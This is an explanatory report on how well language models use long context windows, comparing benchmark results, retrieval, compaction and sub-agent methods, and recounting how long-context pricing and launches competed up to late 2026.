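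Another of their tests, closer to real work, used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and letting models think before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Given the full history, it wrongly answered that the dates weren't there.

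The position of material in an input seems to matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Older models were known for using material in the middle less well than material at either end. Hong and colleagues found no notable effect of position in their hidden-sentence test. But when models had to copy out a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they most often put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in longer sequences. More recently, Yen and colleagues tested how well models track orders in a simulated market. Listing the orders from newest to oldest moved the latest ones from the end of the input to the start, but changed most scores by less than three points.

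These experiments show that extra text alone can lower accuracy, at least in models from mid-2025. Recall has improved so much since then that the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect today.

### Tracking changes and learning patterns

LEAPS covers the two abilities that recall tests leave out, state tracking and pattern learning, with six datasets for each. Yen and colleagues ran 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They generated half the datasets artificially and built the other half from real material, mostly from 2026, so models could not have memorized the answers in training.

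The simplest state-tracking task is a version of the shell game. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the input lists one swap after another. The model must give the final positions of the balls on one table. Other tasks involve piles of coins, a market with ten traders, and a series of commands for training AI models. Two use real changes to public software projects. In one, the model gets some files and a sequence of edits and must write out a few lines as they stand after the last edit.

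In the pattern-learning tasks, a model must predict behavior from a long record. In one, the record contains rock-paper-scissors games between players with hidden strategies, such as repeating a move after a win. In others, the model must predict which move a particular chess player will make next, how a conference chair would rank papers, how a price will move, or how likely a news event is.

At 512,000 tokens, the five leading commercial models in the study all did almost perfectly on recall. But on the cups, coins and market tasks, they were often no better than a naive strategy, such as placing the balls at random or assuming the coins never moved. Many also barely beat naive strategies on pattern learning, especially in forecasting.

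The same models did considerably better at shorter lengths. The table gives their average results as standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
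| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Naive strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

At 8,000 tokens, the five models were almost equally good at state tracking. At 128,000 tokens, all five did worse, by very different amounts, but still did much better than the naive strategies. Performance on pattern learning changed less, which is disappointing because the longer inputs contained roughly 16 times as much evidence. Only GPT-5.6 Terra did better with them.

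Simple arithmetic suggests why state tracking declines so steeply. Suppose each swap in the cups task takes 15 tokens, so that 128,000 tokens hold about 8,500 swaps, of which about 85 concern the table in question. If any mistake leads to a wrong answer, then:

chance of a correct answer = (chance of handling one swap correctly) ^ (number of relevant swaps)

At 8,000 tokens, with five relevant swaps, a model that handles 99% of them correctly would get the right answer 95% of the time. Its success rate would fall to 43% at 128,000 tokens and 3% at 512,000. Even very reliable recall of single facts is not enough when an answer depends on hundreds of them in order.

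Some models scored as much as 80% lower with 128,000 tokens of input than with 8,000. Part of the decline among open-weight models comes from the test settings. Yen and colleagues gave thinking models 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, and adding these to a 128,000-token input exceeded some models' context windows. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell to zero at that length even on simple recall.

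Several open-weight models also did worse than their non-reasoning versions, in two cases by up to a full standard deviation. They often tried to write out every swap, including those on the other 99 tables, and ran out of tokens. In a price-prediction task, GPT-OSS-120B generalized from two examples in which the answer matched the last number, and didn't use the rest of the input. Raising the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes helped, but doubling it again did not.

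These results matter less for real work when the model has another way to get the answer. An agent that could write code would solve the cups task with a short program, and a coding agent can open a file to check its contents. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, arguing that many real tasks have too little structure for a program. The results apply better where nobody has recorded the current state, such as in a contract negotiation where the parties have changed their terms over hundreds of emails.

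The low forecasting scores are weaker evidence, because prices are hard to predict and it isn't known how well even a perfect reader of the same data could do. Averaged over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy on the two price-prediction tasks was about 23%, compared with about 20% for always choosing the same answer. The rock-paper-scissors task is a fairer test, because the researchers know each player's true strategy.

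The commercial models were also tested on only 50 questions per dataset, enough to show large drops but not to rank models with similar scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Harder searches at the same length

An input can also become harder to use without becoming longer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters (128,000 tokens) and asked them to find five consecutive strings that were in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each in order except for two swapped strings. They also ran the task on real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, where the target was six to ten words long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort.

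| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, decoys next to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, decoys next to the target | 93 | 68 | 56 |

In lists of random strings, eight scattered decoys reduced a nearly perfect score to almost zero. The same decoys did not lower the score when they were grouped together near the target. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find quickly and then check in detail. Scattered decoys did much less damage in real documents, so the collapse may depend partly on how artificial the lists are.

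Another variant fitted 60,000 shorter strings into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even though it could write up to 128,000 tokens in both cases. The number of items a model has to check can matter more than the number of tokens, so any single figure for usable length is misleading.

The most common cause of failure was reaching the output limit, which was 16,000 tokens in the main tests. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62% to 92%. Yen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from extra thinking, but they went no further than 32,000 tokens and tested different models. A higher limit doesn't always help. Jain and Velingker gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had run out, and it either ran out again or wrote at least 50,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

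Few people need to find alphabetical runs in a list of random letters, and a short program would do it instantly. But the task resembles some real ones, such as checking a long log for the one sequence of events that breaks a rule when many others almost break it.

### Learning new material from short inputs

Some failures have little to do with length. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn something new from their input and apply it. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks and 500 sets of material that models could not know from training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system. In the drone example, the model must turn an operator's plain instructions into precise commands that follow the manual.

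Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so the tasks depend on it. The models did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to discover a rule from experimental data or work within a simulated environment. Many errors came from ignoring something the material stated.

CL-bench's inputs averaged only 10,400 tokens, and the longest had 65,000, so it can't show how performance changes with length. The models it tested are also about a year old. But they failed at most of the tasks even though all the material fitted easily into their windows, so a longer window would not have helped.

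## What does a longer window add to what search, summaries and notes already provide?

A longer window can help only when the material for a task doesn't fit in a shorter one. Even then, a program can often search the material, summarize it or pass it to the model in pieces. Developers have built these workarounds since windows held a few thousand tokens, so the value of a longer window is what it adds to the best of them.

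### What customers put in a long window

In 2023, Anthropic lengthened Claude's window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. To demonstrate the change, its staff loaded *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens) with one line altered to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic. The model found the altered line in 22 seconds. But a program could have got the same answer with the old window by feeding in the book in about nine pieces, because a software engineer is so out of place in a novel from 1925 that the model could spot the line without seeing the rest of the book.

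Contracts are harder to divide. Anthropic quotes a customer whose lawyers load five successive drafts of a 100-page partnership agreement. At 500 pages per 200,000 tokens, those drafts fill Claude's older context window, leaving no room for a question. A lawyer who compared two drafts at a time could miss that a clause disappeared in the second draft and came back in the fourth.

In code, a change to one file can break another. The makers of Devin Review, an agent that checks proposed changes to software, said that large changes did not fit in a 200,000-token window, so their agent had to read them in pieces and lost track of dependencies between files.

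Agents that run for hours fill the window with their own tool results. Another customer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use over 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and source code for the cause of a fault. Compaction then removes details that the agent still needs, and the user ends up "debugging in circles".

Anthropic chose these testimonials for a product launch, and few of them include numbers. One company reported 15% fewer compactions with the million-token window, a small change for a window five times as long. Another raised its limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall, perhaps because it no longer had to reread material.

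Recordings need a long window mainly when the sound or pictures themselves matter. Anthropic estimated that 100,000 tokens hold the transcript of about six hours of speech, so a million hold about 60 hours. At 300 tokens a second, an hour of video with sound takes over 60 times as many tokens as its transcript. With a short window, a product has to cut the video into clips or sample fewer frames, and it may miss connections between distant scenes.

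### Many worked examples in one prompt

A long window might also replace some retraining. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues reported that hundreds of worked examples in a prompt could match fine-tuning (further training of a model's weights) on some tasks, including translation. Salim, Carlin and colleagues note in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) that the longest prompt did not always give the best result. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reported that accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

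The same study tested whether the model needed to relate the examples to one another. When each example could draw only on nearby ones but the new case could draw on all of them, accuracy hardly fell. This suggests that the model was mostly finding examples that resembled the new case, which a search program can also do.

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models on tasks where the most similar examples are enough and tasks where the model has to take in all of them. The leading models did well with up to 64,000 tokens when similar examples were enough, but many models got much worse at only 16,000 when they needed every example. Long prompts therefore worked best on the tasks where search would have been a good substitute.

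Newer results are less impressive than those of 2024. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 8 to 512 raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%. A model that the researchers had trained specifically to learn from examples gained over 15%, so training limited the gains more than the window did.

Salim and colleagues tested translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese with up to a million tokens of examples in the window. Quality stopped improving after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, then dropped when the examples filled more than about half the window, in some cases below the quality with no examples. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep improving with more examples.

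Finding enough examples can also be difficult. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) covered 18 datasets, some of which had too few examples to fill the window.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

The best-known demonstration of learning from a long input uses Kalamang, a recently documented language that was absent from models' training data. In the benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, a model receives a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and translates sentences to and from English. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 used this test to compare the model with a person who was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that this person also rated both sets of translations, which could have biased the comparison.

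Aycock and colleagues separated the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different combinations of them. They scored the translations out of 100 by how closely the words and letters matched those of a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length (words) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
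| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A small selection of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The whole book worked at most slightly better than the glossed examples, which are less than a quarter as long. For translation into Kalamang, a selection of about 800 words worked better than the whole book, and a small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini when it was given the whole book.

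Meta's *Llama 4* page reports scores on the same benchmark with half the book and with all of it. For the larger model, Maverick, adding the second half lowered the score for translation into Kalamang from 54.0 to 50.8 and raised the score for translation into English from 46.4 to 46.7. The smaller model, Scout, scored slightly worse in both directions.

The original experiment showed that a model can learn some of an unfamiliar language from its input, but it is poor evidence that long windows help, because most of the benefit came from text that fits in a short one. A current model might benefit more from the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

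### Search and stores of facts

In the usual form of retrieval, a program splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Simpler versions match keywords. The model cannot use a passage that the search misses, and the search is most likely to miss one when the answer combines several parts of a document.

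*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with safety manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. One example question is what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when the safety limit is 200. The answer depends on how the limit is defined, what stopping time means and how the control system behaves, which the manual covers in different places. Two small OpenAI models answered 162 questions with either all three manuals or retrieved passages in the window.

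With the full manuals, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for retrieval by meaning and about 61% for retrieval by keyword. The full manuals led to the right answer in 52 cases where retrieval by meaning failed, but the reverse happened in 27. Response times did not differ significantly.

Including the full manuals in the prompt used 248,000 tokens per question, while retrieval used 8,400, which made the long prompt 26 times as expensive. But Hamilton and colleagues counted the full price of reading the manuals for every question. If the manuals stay cached between questions, a 90% discount cuts the average cost per question from 11.8 cents to about 1.2 cents, which is less than three times the 0.45 cents that retrieval cost. Each additional correct answer from the long prompt would then cost about 10 cents instead of $1.50.

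A store of extracted facts is cheaper still to query, but it can lose much more. In *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026), a small model condensed chat histories of about 101,600 tokens into facts averaging 2,900 tokens per user. For each question, a search selected the 20 most relevant facts. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the selected facts. On a test of users' habits and preferences, the gap was only seven percentage points.

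Building the store cost 4.4 cents per conversation, while answering one question from the full history cost 2.9 cents. Even with caching, the store became cheaper after about ten questions and saved 26% by the twentieth. Using the full text therefore makes sense for a customer who asks one question about a long history, while a personal assistant that answers questions daily has more reason to use a store.

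Retrieving the original text seems to lose less than extracting facts from it. *ZenBrain* (2026), a paper on a memory system, reports a score of 47.7% with retrieved parts of conversations and 52.2% with the full history, which took 110 times as many input tokens. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used different models, so the gap they found between extracted facts and the full history is only roughly comparable with this one. Other comparisons have reached contradictory conclusions, according to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026).

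### Programs that read for the model

Retrieval usually selects passages before the model starts work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets the model decide how to examine the input. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session and initially gives the model only the text's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the text, split it or read it line by line. The code can also call a language model on any piece and store the replies in other variables.

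A model could, for example, use a program to split 10 million tokens of documents into 1,000 parts, run a cheaper model on each part, and combine the outputs. No single window holds the full text. The program can also assemble the answer from variables, so the answer can exceed the model's output limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which they say has a 272,000-token window, and used GPT-5-mini for the calls that process pieces of the input. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per task. In the counting task, the model must classify nearly every line of the input and count the results. In the pairs task, it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

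| Method | Questions on 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Code questions (23,000–4.2 million) | Counting (131,000) | Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input in GPT-5's window | 0 (too long) | 24.0 ($0.13) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 22.0 ($0.06) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
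| OpenCode agent, input in a file | 94.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model | 91.3 ($0.99) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The recursive method was far ahead only on the pairs task, which had a short input but required a huge number of comparisons. On the other three tasks, an ordinary coding agent did about as well when the researchers put the text in a file. When they put the text in the agent's window instead, it scored 32 on the counting task, 20 points lower, even though the window could have held the input twice. Moving text out of the window can therefore help even when there is room for it.

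Some of the comparisons give the new method an advantage. Compaction used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write its summaries because GPT-5 would have cost too much. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models make better use of long inputs. The recursive method's average costs also don't show that a few runs became very expensive when the model struggled to find an answer.

More layers of recursion raised GPT-5's score on pairs to 76, but models that were weaker at programming benefited less. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, often wrote faulty code, and its recursive calls had the same problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the results with DeepSeek and Kimi models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and much higher token use.

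### Summaries, notes and sub-agents

An agent's material accumulates as it works, whereas documents exist before anyone asks about them. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, use the same basic loop. The model calls a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses the next step. A long task eventually fills any window unless there is some way to remove material.

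Compaction is the most common way to make room in the context window. As *CompactionRL* (2026) describes it, when the remaining space falls below a threshold, the program prompts the model to summarize whatever it will need to continue. The new context contains the summary and the last few exchanges word for word. Anthropic also offers tool-result clearing, which deletes old results that the agent can fetch again but keeps a record of each call. Anthropic's memory tool lets the agent write notes to files and reopen them later, even in another session.

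Agents often compact their context long before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. An agent that followed this advice would use at most about a tenth of a million-token window. Anthropic also advertises the longer window as a way to compact less often, so the best threshold evidently depends on the work.

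The damage from compaction also depends on the type of task and when compaction happens. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed successfully, compacted the history at various points and let the agent continue from there. It tested summaries written by twelve leading models. Later compaction did more damage to search tasks and less to coding tasks, probably because a coding agent's work is already in its files, whereas a search agent's findings may exist only in the context that the summary replaces.

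Coding agents still lose information when their history is summarized. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes summaries that compress an agent's latest discoveries along with everything else, so the agent has to use tokens and time rediscovering what it lost. But if the whole history is kept, the window still contains old copies of files that the agent has since edited, a problem that *StateTape* (2026) is designed to correct. A longer window has room for more of these outdated copies.

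Notes can recover some of what search misses. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of agents' memory for their past work, agents answered 42.8% of questions correctly with search alone. Adding notes on each past task raised this to 51.0%.

Sub-agents divide the work instead of shortening the record. A lead agent gives each one a fresh window and part of the task, and receives a short report back. According to the website *Context Engineering*, Anthropic reported that a research system of this kind performed 90.2% better than a single agent. Research suits the method because several agents can investigate separate questions at once. When the parts of a task depend on each other, the lead agent has to predict what each sub-agent will need.

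### LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same office tasks. In one task, an agent must compile a student's final exams into a spreadsheet, using announcements on a course website and emails. The researchers can add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails without changing the instructions. They measure how much material the task involves by running the necessary tools with a script and counting the tokens in everything an agent would need to read.

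The researchers adapted the benchmark's 15 such tasks from an earlier test called Toolathlon. Local copies replace services such as Google Calendar and the database Snowflake. The researchers generated five versions of every task at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, which makes 75 per size. A script checks the final files and databases, and a single error counts as failure.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Success at 8,000 (%) | At 32,000 (%) | At 128,000 (%) | At 256,000 (%) |
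|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

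At 8,000 tokens, the top three closed models succeeded about as often as the four open-weight ones. Zeng and colleagues report that the closed models succeeded two to three times as often in the longer settings, though the averages in the table give 2.5 times at 128,000 tokens and 3.6 times at 256,000. One open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.1, nearly matched the closed Gemini 3 Flash at 128,000 tokens. Window length can't explain the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash failed more than 80% of the tasks in the largest setting even though its window could hold four times as much.

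Many agents stopped looking too soon. As the environment grew beyond 96,000 tokens, most models hardly increased the amount they read. One agent had to find certain products in an online shop that listed more than 200, but it stopped after fetching the first 100 and finding no match. Other agents ignored the emails, changed column names they were instructed to keep, or copied a machine reading of 1.61 as 2.46.

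Only part of the decline comes from length. More courses also mean more exams to record, and every extra entry is another chance to fail. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones probably score higher, but the comparison of methods is still useful. The next table shows success rates at 128,000 tokens.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
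| Clearing old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Telling the model how much room remains | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Compaction changed each model's score by two tasks out of 75, which could easily be chance. The test was also weak for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, because their compaction started at 200,000 tokens and their average runs without it lasted only 101,000 and 141,000 tokens. Notes helped these two closed models and may have hurt DeepSeek-V3.2.

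Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three. The model writes a short program that fetches every page of the product list, instead of stopping after the first, and returns only the matches. The other products never enter the window. The method also shortened the runs, from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, so it saved money as well as raising accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of this method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. But it fell to 26.7% inside Claude Agent, Anthropic's ready-made framework, which encourages using sub-agents. In some runs, Claude started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with much of its window already full.

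### Which tasks need one window

A task needs one long window when the answer depends on relations among many distant parts of the material, and nobody can say in advance which parts matter or write a program to compare them. The lawyer with five drafts may be in this position, as may an engineer tracing an outage through logs whose relevance becomes clear only at the end. Substitutes help little when a model has to understand its material as a whole. On CL-bench, the test of learning from unfamiliar rules and manuals, twelve methods for managing context gave only limited gains over putting everything in the window, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). But those inputs are short, so although each task's material needs to be in one window, that window doesn't have to be long.

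For most other uses, a long window makes the product simpler to build. Substitutes come close to the full window or beat it at looking up facts in manuals, counting entries, choosing worked examples and fixing code, but someone has to build the search system, decide where to cut the documents and check what the summaries leave out. Hamilton and colleagues note that many small manufacturers lack the expertise to build custom systems. Such a firm can put three manuals in a prompt and ask questions the same day, and with caching it pays only a few times as much per question as it would with search.

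The main benefit of a longer window is this reduction in engineering work, and it goes to customers whose material fits in the new window but not the old one. A company with 50 million tokens of files needs a search system whether the window holds 200,000 tokens or a million, and once it has one, the difference in length matters much less.

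## Do longer windows win customers, and how have rivals answered?

If a longer window saves customers engineering work, it should attract some of them, and rivals should respond. The early launches look like this kind of competition. In May 2023 Anthropic offered Claude with a 100,000-token window, about three times the longest that OpenAI was selling a month later. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on November 6, 2023, when it introduced GPT-4 Turbo with 128,000 tokens. Fifteen days later Anthropic released Claude 2.1 with 200,000.

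### Replies in days and in years

| Length to match | First seller | Reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 100,000 | Claude, May 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (128,000), November 2023 | 6 months |
| 128,000 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (200,000), November 2023 | 15 days |
| 1 million | Gemini 1.5, May 2024 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 11 months |
| 1 million | Gemini 1.5, May 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | 15 months |
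| 1 million | Gemini 1.5, May 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 21 months |
| 1 million | Gemini 1.5, May 2024 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 22 months |

Google had already shown the million-token window to a limited group of customers in February 2024. The last four delays are each three months longer if counted from then.

Rivals first answered Google in secondary products. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only to programmers at launch, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Cheaper GPT-4.1 Models to Attract Enterprise Clients* described the launch as part of a race for business customers, for whom cost was a major obstacle. GPT-4.1 was 26% cheaper than GPT-4o for a typical query, and OpenAI raised its discount for cached input from 50% to 75% at the same time. Thomson Reuters reported that its legal assistant was 17% more accurate at reviewing several long documents with GPT-4.1, but the model had also improved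 in other ways, so the gain can't be credited to the longer window alone.

These delays don't measure how long a rival needed to build a longer window, because they include time spent deciding when it was worth selling. For Anthropic, that was most of the delay. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that all three models in the family could accept more than a million tokens, and that it might offer this to selected customers, but it sold them with 200,000. It began selling a million tokens with Sonnet 4 17 months after that launch, and with an Opus model 23 months after it. Anthropic may have judged that the models used such long inputs too poorly, or that the cost was too high.

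The order of the launches doesn't show that one caused another. Claude 2.1 came out fifteen days after GPT-4 Turbo, which is too short a time to train and test a new model, so Anthropic must have had it well under way already. At most, OpenAI's launch could have changed the release date or the window length Anthropic chose to offer. Rivals also read the same research and buy similar chips, which can bring them to the same length at about the same time.

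Some launches will fall close together by chance. If two rivals each release a model every two months on average, at random times, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will release a model in the 15 days after any given launch. Releases that lengthen a window are rarer, so coincidence is a weaker explanation for the timing of Claude 2.1. Showing that it was a reply would require evidence of a changed plan, such as internal messages about bringing the release forward.

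### From length to price

By March 2026 all three developers offered million-token windows, and competition shifted to price. Each had a long-context surcharge, a higher price per token for requests above a set length. For its Pro model, Google charged $2 per million input tokens in requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 in longer ones, while the output price rose from $12 to $18. This increase in the output price is the 50% in Pope's estimate. OpenAI also doubled its input price and raised its output price by half, for requests above 272,000 tokens. In September 2026 it still listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output in short requests, and at $20 and $75 in long ones. Anthropic's surcharge above 200,000 tokens also roughly doubled the input price, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic makes a pricing change that matters for Claude's longest prompts*.

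The cost of serving a request rises gradually with its length, but these prices jumped at a threshold. OpenAI and Google applied the higher rate to the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold. With GPT-6 Astra, a single token over 272,000 raised the price of the input from $2.72 to $5.44. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) points out that splitting a 300,000-token job for Gemini 3.1 Pro in two can cost less than sending it whole. The input costs 60 cents in two halves and $1.20 as a single request. The surcharge therefore encouraged customers to split up their material, which a long window is supposed to make unnecessary.

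On March 13, 2026, Anthropic removed its surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI and Google kept theirs. Anthropic also gave long requests the same rate limits as short ones. Its Max, Team and Enterprise subscriptions began to include the million-token window for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Subscribers had previously needed to pay for extra usage to get it.

The table shows the cost of a request with 900,000 input tokens under each scheme, without caching. A 10,000-token answer would add between 15 and 75 cents.

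| Model | Input price per million tokens at this length | Cost of 900,000 tokens | Cost at the model's short-request rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, before March 13, 2026 | about $10 | about $9.00 | $4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after March 13, 2026 | $5 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $4 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $20 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | $8 | $7.20 | $7.20 |
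| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1, 2026 | $4 | $3.60 | $3.60 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, assumes that OpenAI has dropped its long-context surcharge. OpenAI's price list still had separate long-context prices when the company added GPT-6.1 Sol, but by late November it showed only one set of prices. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the change, and it still warns on a help page that long context may bring additional charges in some products. If the old doubling still applies, the request costs $14.40.

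Google Cloud lists one rate for each Gemini 4 model and keeps a higher rate above 200,000 tokens only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Input costs 25% less with Gemini 4 Neon than with Gemini 3.1 Pro in long requests, but 50% more in short ones. Neon is newer and may be worth more, but customers with short requests may also be subsidizing long ones. Anthropic, by contrast, cut the price of long requests and left the price of short ones unchanged.

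Prices are better evidence than launches of how strongly rivals felt the pressure, because a company can change a price in a day. Google had a flat rate on Argon by October 2026, about seven months after Anthropic's move, and OpenAI dropped its separate prices for long requests after about eight. If many customers had left over the surcharge, both companies would probably have acted sooner. They may also have kept it to limit long requests while chips were scarce.

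By the time OpenAI dropped the separate prices, it was competing on things other than window length. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the quality of the models' work and their low cost per task. The new flagship's window is 1,050,000 tokens, the same as its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Compare models*. Its prices of $8 for input and $40 for output match those of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which came out earlier the same month.

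For agents, the price of cached input matters more than the surcharge. Rereading 900,000 cached tokens with GPT-6 Astra cost $1.80 at the long-context rate. If the surcharge is gone, the same reread costs 36 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fifth as much. Of the $1.44 saved, 90 cents comes from ending the surcharge, which doubled the price, and 54 cents from a lower price for all cached input.

### How long are real prompts?

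Few requests need close to a million tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average prompt on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through one account, grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in roughly two years. The average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. The study covered 100 trillion tokens of traffic, and the researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

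Programming accounted for most of the growth. Requests to write, explain or debug code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens of input, while other requests stayed short and changed little. The customers sending these long inputs were also the fastest-growing group, with programming's share of all tokens rising from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by November.

If the mean is about 6,000 tokens, fewer than about 3% of requests can exceed 200,000, because 3% would account for every token on the platform. But a small share of requests can hold a large share of the tokens, and developers charge by the token. If 1% of requests had 300,000 tokens each, they would make up half of all input. The average is therefore enough to establish that most requests don't need a long window, but not how much revenue depends on one.

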